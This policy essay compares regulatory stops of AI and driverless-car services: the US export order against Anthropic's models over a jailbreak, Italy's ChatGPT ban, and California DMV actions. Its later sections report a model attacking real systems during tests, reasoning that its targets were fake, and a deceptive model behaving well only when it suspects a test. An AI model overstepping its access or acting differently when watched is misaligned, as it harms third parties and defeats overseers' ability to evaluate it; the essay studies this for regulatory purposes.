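Others suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. An administration official told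 Axios that Anthropic was singled out for a more technical reason: no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic said from the start that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described them as minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to other models would halt nearly every new frontier release. Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

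When the dispute ended, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company reported one case, not mentioned in its first statement, in which Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports her view that defenders make such requests all the time, and that any attempt to block them would only make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, but most of them can't have seen the report.

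A reasonable reply is that the Amazon researchers showed a safeguard could fail, and that the harmless results of one test don't show what a skilled attacker could have obtained. Mowshowitz, who thought the order baseless, took this reply seriously enough to propose a test to settle it. The test would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found a serious weakness that weaker models miss. One person would attack the software using Fable and the jailbreak, and others would try with the weaker models, to see whether Fable gets further. The experiment would take few resources by the standards of this dispute, but neither side has published one.

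The government hasn't published any technical evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, which had acted against the old safeguards, but the only account of CAISI's finding comes from Anthropic.

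The public evidence on this jailbreak favours Anthropic, but most of it came from Anthropic or people it chose, which is a large caveat. A regulator that wants the public to believe it acted on good grounds has to publish some of those grounds, even if it leaves out the jailbreak technique.

### A stretched export law

Lutnick's letter stayed private until journalists obtained it. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. Other AI developers had nothing official to check their models against, whereas OSHA's press releases let neighbouring firms check their own guardrails.

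The news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026) says that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026) says that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the risk but gave no evidence for it.

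He relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that nobody had used it before. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a rule about particular countries had never before been used to restrict every foreign person in the world.

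It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Mayer Brown, the department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

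Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best answer, distillation. A foreign lab can train its own model on another model's replies to huge numbers of questions, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed in court, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

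Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A blanket ban would still require showing that the filters didn't work. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

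### How the models came back

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had good commercial reasons to, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that an open fight with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 listed American companies and agencies use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

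Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

The company also agreed to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter lists three looser commitments, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In it, he reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing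 over the order, so it had reason to be critical, but the text it quotes supports the criticism.

Four House members from both parties had asked for these criteria in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the fault first, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would get the order lifted. Those are good questions for any regulator to answer in the order itself.

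A future order may be less damaging. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it can collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can tell which users are foreign, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Users would have to hand over more personal information, though, and the Garante might object to that.

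### What customers lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Legion LegalTech, a small American company with employees in Canada, said it had. It sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, the company claimed that every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, though a young company in a lawsuit has reasons to present its losses as severe. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never decided whether the order was legal.

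The loss of Mythos probably mattered more. Anthropic had just opened it to more than 150 organisations, many of which were using it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers got similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said the restriction shortened the time defenders had to prepare. Nobody has measured the harm, and two weeks is a short time to measure it over.

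Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Lawfare describes a loss of trust that will be difficult to repair, and mentions a Japanese lab that advertised its new model as free of export control risk. Even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models. If many customers follow that advice, orders like this one will be able to shut down fewer of the models in use.

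The order seems to have influenced other developers. Kessler described general deterrence when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. On the day Mythos partly returned, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

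Such deterrence could also make firms less open. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might see little reason to co-operate with voluntary testing if the government acts this harshly on results they consider wrong. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards, because the next request might be much better justified.

He has a point. A few days offline would have cost Anthropic far less than the 18 days did, and a provider that argues first leaves a regulator with little choice except a formal order. But if providers routinely obey requests made by phone, courts will have nothing to review, and a government could use such a request to punish a company it dislikes.

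### The two orders compared

| | Italy, ChatGPT | United States, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU privacy law | Export control law |
| Reasons | Published, with the alleged breaches | In a private letter that journalists obtained, with no evidence |
| Notice | None, and the order took effect at once | A request hours earlier, then an order with immediate effect |
| Scope | Data of people in Italy | All foreign nationals, and in practice every user |
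| Conditions for return | Published 12 days later, with dates | Negotiated in private |
| Appeal | To an ordinary court | None offered in the letters, and no ruling in the customer's lawsuit |
| Offline for | Four weeks | 18 days for Fable, 14 for some Mythos users |
| Financial penalty | €15 million, suspended by a court in 2025 | None |

Each government prohibited something that the firm couldn't stop doing without switching the service off, though neither formally ordered a shutdown. The firm then decided how much to switch off. Only Italy lost ChatGPT because OpenAI could sort visitors by country, but everyone lost Fable because Anthropic couldn't sort them by nationality. The harm an order does to bystanders therefore depends partly on which controls the provider had built before the regulator acted.

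Italy's order was better designed in most respects, but it had a weaker reason for urgency. Privacy notices and age checks could have waited a month with ChatGPT still running. If the American government was right about Fable, a month's delay could have been very dangerous, so an immediate halt was the right tool, much as a prohibition notice is for an unsupported trench. But the need for speed doesn't excuse the American order's other flaws. The Garante also acted without warning, yet it published its reasons the next day and a list of required changes within a fortnight.

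The shorter American shutdown doesn't show that private negotiation works faster, because Anthropic is a very large company with direct access to senior officials. A small provider with no published list of requirements to work from might have waited much longer.

The two cases would also differ on appeal under the British rule from the Chevron case, which lets a tribunal use later test results to decide whether a danger existed. Anthropic's tests of eight other models would count as evidence, and the government would have had to produce evidence of its own.

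### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

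Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the answers:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much work does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

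The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if there is no quick fix. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Under that rule, if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could do what Fable did, the finding that took Fable offline would be a CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. Officials worried about what else the bypass might unlock would presumably have scored it higher. The scale gives the two sides common terms, but they would still need the experiment Mowshowitz proposed before they could agree on a score.

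Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Comparing a model with its competitors is sensible when deciding whether to suspend it, because switching off Fable protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from eight other models. The comparison is a worse guide to whether the whole industry is safe enough. If every provider's model becomes equally helpful to attackers, none of their jailbreaks will score anything. Under HSE's model, by contrast, a factory with unguarded saws gets the same result whether or not its competitors' saws are guarded.

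The draft also does not specify who scores jailbreaks. A provider that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in giving them low scores for capability gain. While Fable was still offline, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a more independent arrangement. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each new jailbreak report, reproduce the attack, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity before the government decides how to respond. Testing across the industry would have shown officials within days whether Fable was unusual.

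## Driverless cars in California

Italy and the US government had to use laws written for other purposes to stop a chatbot. California has rules written for driverless cars, and its regulators have used them against two robotaxi companies. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 and never got them back. In November 2026, Waymo lost only the use of freeways.

### Who issues the permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car can be on the road. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose fare rules build on the DMV's permits, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter to Waymo. When the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, the company still needed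 the Commission's approval before it could start in San Diego, according to CBS News.

Few companies get through every stage. A California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six with a permit to test without one, and only one or two with a current deployment permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe. In its application, it must name the roads, areas and conditions the cars are designed for and certify that the cars can't drive themselves anywhere else.

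Driverless cars are illegal without a permit, so the DMV can stop a whole fleet by suspending the company's permit. It doesn't have to prove an offence first, and police can impound any car that keeps running. If the company challenges an immediate suspension, it has to show why the suspension should end, whereas HSE has to justify a prohibition notice to a tribunal. The weak point is that the DMV's director, or an official the director picks, conducts the hearing. Macrory wanted an independent tribunal for this sort of decision.

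No general-purpose AI model needs a permit like this in the EU, California or New York.

### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped with her underneath, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

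Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and the company didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the material proactively.

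On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no end date. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The order gave two reasons. First, the car had put the woman at risk of further injury, and other Cruise cars might do the same. Second, by leaving out the car's second movement, Cruise had made it harder for the DMV to judge whether its cars were safe. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cites a DMV rule that made misrepresenting safety information a ground for immediate suspension in its own right.

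The DMV had earlier taken a milder step, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars was involved in an incident with a fire engine, according to InsideEVs.

Cruise's cars kept running for ten days before the DMV had the full footage, and for another eleven days afterwards. An inspector who finds workers in an unsupported trench doesn't take eleven days to get them out. The DMV may have needed the time to analyse the footage and write an order that would survive a challenge, but the delay makes the emergency look less urgent than the DMV suggested in its order.

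### The fines, and the end of the business

Within three days of the order, Cruise grounded its driverless cars nationwide, including in states where no regulator had told it to (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*), and the fines came much later.

| Agency | Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
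| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

All three agencies punished Cruise for what it reported rather than for how its car drove. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of that amount, which was too small to have had much influence on the decision. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The suspension had made both problems worse, because Waymo kept carrying passengers during the fourteen months Cruise was off the road in California.

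It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the concealment. If Cruise had played the whole video on 3 October, the DMV could still have suspended it, because the danger was sufficient grounds. But the danger came from a software fault, and Cruise recalled its cars the following month to change how they behave after a crash. A software update can't restore trust lost through concealment. The DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their cars, so once it had reason to doubt Cruise's account of one crash, it also had reason to doubt the evidence that the repair worked.

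My best reading of the order is that the danger led to the suspension and the concealment did much to prolong it. One case can't prove that, and Cruise might have struggled to win back passengers after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even if it had been fully honest.

### Smaller steps than suspension

In 2023 the DMV could ask for a smaller fleet or suspend the permit, but it had few options in between. The rules it adopted in April 2026 add intermediate steps. The table summarises the main steps in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

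| Measure | When it applies | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law | The company tells the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
| Request for information | An incident, or a credible report of one | A reasonable time, shorter if the hazard may be imminent |
| Restriction on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or an order to put a person back in the car | The problem doesn't require a full suspension | At once if the hazard is imminent |
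| Suspension or revocation | Any breach of the rules, or an unreasonable risk | After 30 days' notice |
| Immediate suspension or revocation | Misrepresented safety information, an open recall or an imminent hazard, among others | At once |

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue the notices when a car has no driver to ticket. The rules attach no fine to a notice, so its main use is as a record. Each notice gives the time, place and alleged violation, which is roughly the detail missing from the New South Wales data on repeat sanctions. However, a notice left in the car after a traffic stop reaches the DMV through the company, the channel that failed in the Cruise case.

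According to its release, the DMV can also limit the cars' speed. Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

The rules are clearer about when to ease a sanction than when to impose a tougher one. When a company shows that it has dealt with the problem, the DMV must lift the restriction. But the rules don't specify how many notices should lead to a restriction, or when a restriction has failed and a suspension should follow. HSE's inspectors have a table for the equivalent decision. California has so few robotaxi companies that DMV officials can probably judge each case on its merits, but an operator would struggle to predict their decisions.

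### Waymo and the freeways

On 18 May 2026, cars operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, drove into active freeway construction zones. It was the company's first freeway trouble of the year. Restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June the company recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Such a recall formally notifies NHTSA that a product has a defect and needs a remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update.

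Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from freeways across the state, calling its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order covers paid rides and driverless tests, and stays in force until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

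The DMV announced the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The delay put nobody at extra risk, because the cars were already off the freeways, but other driverless-car companies lost six days in which they could have checked their own software for the same fault.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only places outside California where its cars used freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

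### The injury comparison

In September, Waymo compared its record over 271 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. It counted 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

Waymo chose the method, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% difference (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

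These numbers are a decent argument against suspending Waymo altogether. At the rates in the insurers' study, there would be nearly three more crashes per million miles if passengers went back to cars with human drivers. But the average crash rate over all roads can be low despite a serious problem on one type of road, so the numbers are a poor argument against the freeway order. The people most at risk in a closed lane are road workers on foot, who have reason to think no traffic is coming.

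The lack of injuries also doesn't show that the closed lanes were safe. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports eleven entries into closed lanes. If each entry had a 24% chance of hurting somebody, all eleven would still pass without an injury about one time in twenty. The true risk could be far lower, but eleven entries without an injury can't establish that. An HSE inspector doesn't have to wait for an injury before acting either.

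### Two recalls, one without a fix

On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person is directing traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its cars and that some of the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already sent out an update for the hand-signal fault (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). On 28 November it still had no final fix for closed lanes, and its cars were still off the freeways.

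The DMV can immediately suspend driverless cars covered by an open recall of their self-driving software. Waymo's closed-lane recall covers all its cars and has no remedy yet, so the DMV could apparently halt the company's whole driverless service in California, including on city streets. It hasn't, which seems right, because a company that expects to lose its permit whenever it admits a defect will take longer to admit one.

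### What a partial stop needs

The DMV stopped only freeway driving, so people could keep taking robotaxis across town and Waymo could keep earning money and collecting data. The DMV could still impose a stronger sanction later. A regulator that is unsure of its evidence can act sooner when a mistake would do less harm, and the DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, compared with 22 days after the Cruise crash.

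A partial stop works only if the hazard arises mainly in the setting that the regulator closes. A full driverless suspension made more sense for the Cruise fault because a car can trap a pedestrian on any street, and no limit on weather, hours or area would have ruled that out. Waymo's hazard is only partly specific to freeways, since cities have roadworks too and the hand-signal fault concerned intersections. The better reason for singling out freeways is that a car entering a closed lane there is likely to be going much faster.

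The operator also has to be able to keep its system out of the closed setting. Waymo's cars track which road they are on, and the permit rules already require the company to define where they can drive. The wholesaler could similarly keep its AI agent away from payments by removing its access to the bank account. That would not fix an agent that uses any stored password it finds, because it would have the same fault in every other task.

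Lifting the restriction may be harder than imposing it. Waymo has already returned to the freeways once this year after corrective action, and its cars then made the same kind of mistake. To request that a restriction be lifted, a company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, but the rules don't require anyone else to test the repair. After a failed fix, the DMV could reasonably ask for a test on a closed course, with lane closures that Waymo hasn't seen in advance.

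### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

The DMV can also order a suspension and hold off on enforcing it. Tesla needs state licences to make and sell cars. It doesn't need a driverless permit for its driver-assistance software, because a person has to supervise the car. In November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

An administrative law judge agreed in November 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of both licences. The next month the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) gives the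 deadline as 90 days. Tesla said that no customer had come forward to complain.

In February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its case. Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, which it says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

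The held-back suspension worked like an improvement notice with a set penalty for ignoring it. Tesla knew what to change and by when, and it changed the name within about two months. Customers and dealers lost nothing. The method suited a breach that Tesla could fix by editing its marketing. Two more months of the old name also added little to the harm. Reaching that point took much longer. Tesla had been using the disputed wording since May 2021, and the DMV took more than two years to get from its accusation to a decision.

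## Which workplace findings carry over to AI developers

A regulator of frontier models could watch each developer individually, much as California can with its few robotaxi companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Adding the Chinese and European ones gives perhaps a dozen, compared with 8 million American workplaces. AI also differs from a factory in how much money is at stake, how inspectors find faults, how widely one order applies, and who reacts to bad publicity.

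### A dozen developers

The workplace method of measuring sanctions fails for AI developers because there are too few of them. The federal inspection lottery covered 13,251 workplaces, which was barely enough to distinguish a 3% fall in injuries from chance. A study's precision grows with the square root of the number of firms in it, so a similar lottery among 12 developers would be about 33 times less precise. If serious incidents vary between developers as much as injuries do between workplaces, the smaller lottery could barely detect the effect of a sanction that prevented every incident.

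The first large fine against an AI developer will set a precedent that every developer's lawyers will read closely, whereas small firms in New South Wales often never heard about cases against their neighbours. General deterrence should therefore reach more of the industry than it did in New South Wales. But developers will mostly learn about the regulator from a precedent. Regulators can't use it to show that the sanction worked, because a developer whose incidents stop after a fine may have replaced the model.

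Software has an advantage over a factory because a regulator can run the same test on it many times. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test had real internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

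If a regulator ordered a repair and then repeated those 43 runs, a fall from nine to one would be hard to explain by chance. So a regulator can measure the effect of a repair on a model, though not that of a sanction on a developer.

The workplace findings carry over much better to deployers than to developers. There are thousands of firms like the wholesaler, many of them small, and some will not know the rules. A regulator could choose which ones to inspect by lottery, as OSHA did.

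### Fines against $17 billion a quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

The EU's 3% cap looks tougher, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic made $1.4 billion in every quarter of 2025, its turnover was $5.6 billion and the largest possible fine in 2026 is about $168 million, less than one day's current sales. Nolan's growth figures imply sales of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and give $11.6 billion in the second, so the year's turnover will reach about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. The maximum fine would then rise to $1.5 billion in 2027. Assuming the Commission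 uses turnover from the year before its decision, it could fine the same breach nine times as much by waiting until January.

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size skips some safety tests, releases a model a month early and sells a tenth more during that month. It gains about $570 million in revenue, or $85 million in profit at the 15% adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported. In Becker's formula, a fine deters this only if the chance of being fined is larger than the gain divided by the fine. The table shows the chance the regulator would need if it always imposed the maximum fine.

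| What the developer counts as its gain | Maximum fine $168m (2026) | Maximum fine $1.5bn (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, $85m | 51% | 6% |
| Extra revenue, $570m | No chance is high enough | 38% |
| A 0.1% rise in the company's value, $1.75bn | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The last row uses Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading in November, which was $1.75 trillion according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors pay for the profits they expect many years from now, so a small lead over rivals can be worth more than any fine based on last year's sales.

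Founders with large shareholdings might well think in terms of the last row. But a $1.5 billion fine would exceed Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, and its managers would surely notice. The British safety fine that changed a multinational's behaviour was a much smaller share of profit.

The finding that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity seems to hold for AI developers, and may even be stronger, because a frontier regulator could examine every one of them. A 6% chance of a fine looks easy to achieve for a skipped test or a late report, because these leave a record, but may be impossible to achieve for a dangerous ability in an AI system that nobody has noticed.

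### Inspecting a model that suspects a test

An unannounced inspection is useful because the inspector sees the workplace roughly as it is on other days. A model could stage compliance as the Canadian workers did, without anyone at the company arranging it.

UK AISI tests models before release and published its latest results in December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news site iFeng also reported this result. The institute's highest rate in the spring was 21.7%, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026*, but that test counted only runs in which a model mentioned the possibility unprompted, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

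Anthropic's own measure is stricter, because it counts the conversations in which signals inside the model link a suspicion of being tested to something the model then did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test was unfair. A model that suspects a test may behave the same anyway, just as a builder may wear a helmet whether or not he thinks a visitor is an inspector. And if the model wonders about tests just as often while doing customers' work, its suspicion can't help it tell the two apart, and the test is still fair. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can distinguish evaluation from real use, and a regulator should want that result alongside any safety test. cheema complains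 that Anthropic has published almost nothing on how suspicion changes its model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, warns that a deceptive model could look harmless during testing and act differently afterwards. It wants outside evaluators to be able to examine models' internal workings as well as question them.

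Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right for an inspector too, since in the July incident the model's belief was wrong and its targets were real people.

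Records of ordinary work partly avoid the problem. An inspector who reads six months of the wholesaler's payment logs sees what the agent did when it had no particular reason to expect a check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 of the company's own transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems. That search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and a fourth case turned up later. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

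Anthropic did this itself, so the result has the same weakness as self-reported injury counts. Outside reviewers have had much less power than a safety inspector. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

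The EU can stop a provider from seeing its evaluators' questions, but the model still receives them and may behave differently than it would in normal use. The workplace finding that inspections reduce harm therefore applies less well to staged tests than to reviews of records that the regulator can demand and check.

### One order for every user

A British improvement notice leads to repairs at one workplace, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer with one update. One notice to such a provider could therefore achieve as much as thousands of workplace notices, which makes repair orders more attractive for AI than for factories.

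Levine and colleagues found that workplace safety inspections in California led to no detectable loss of jobs or sales. This finding carries over to notices but not to suspensions because, unlike those inspections, suspending a model can cut off a tool that thousands of other firms rely on.

Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer can't repair or recall the copies that people have downloaded. A regulator could order websites to remove the files and serve notices on firms that use them. Like HSE, it would have to deal with one site at a time, but it wouldn't know where most of the copies were.

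American lawmakers have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, which is the nearest thing to a recall. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the vetoed SB 1047 included this duty but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept it. The duty also covered modified versions of a model, though no developer could shut down copies on other people's machines. For open-weight models, the important decision comes before release, and studies of what firms do after a notice offer little help with that decision.

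### When two firms' products combine

All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The partner had built the faulty test, Anthropic was responsible for the model that entered other people's systems, and either could have prevented the harm.

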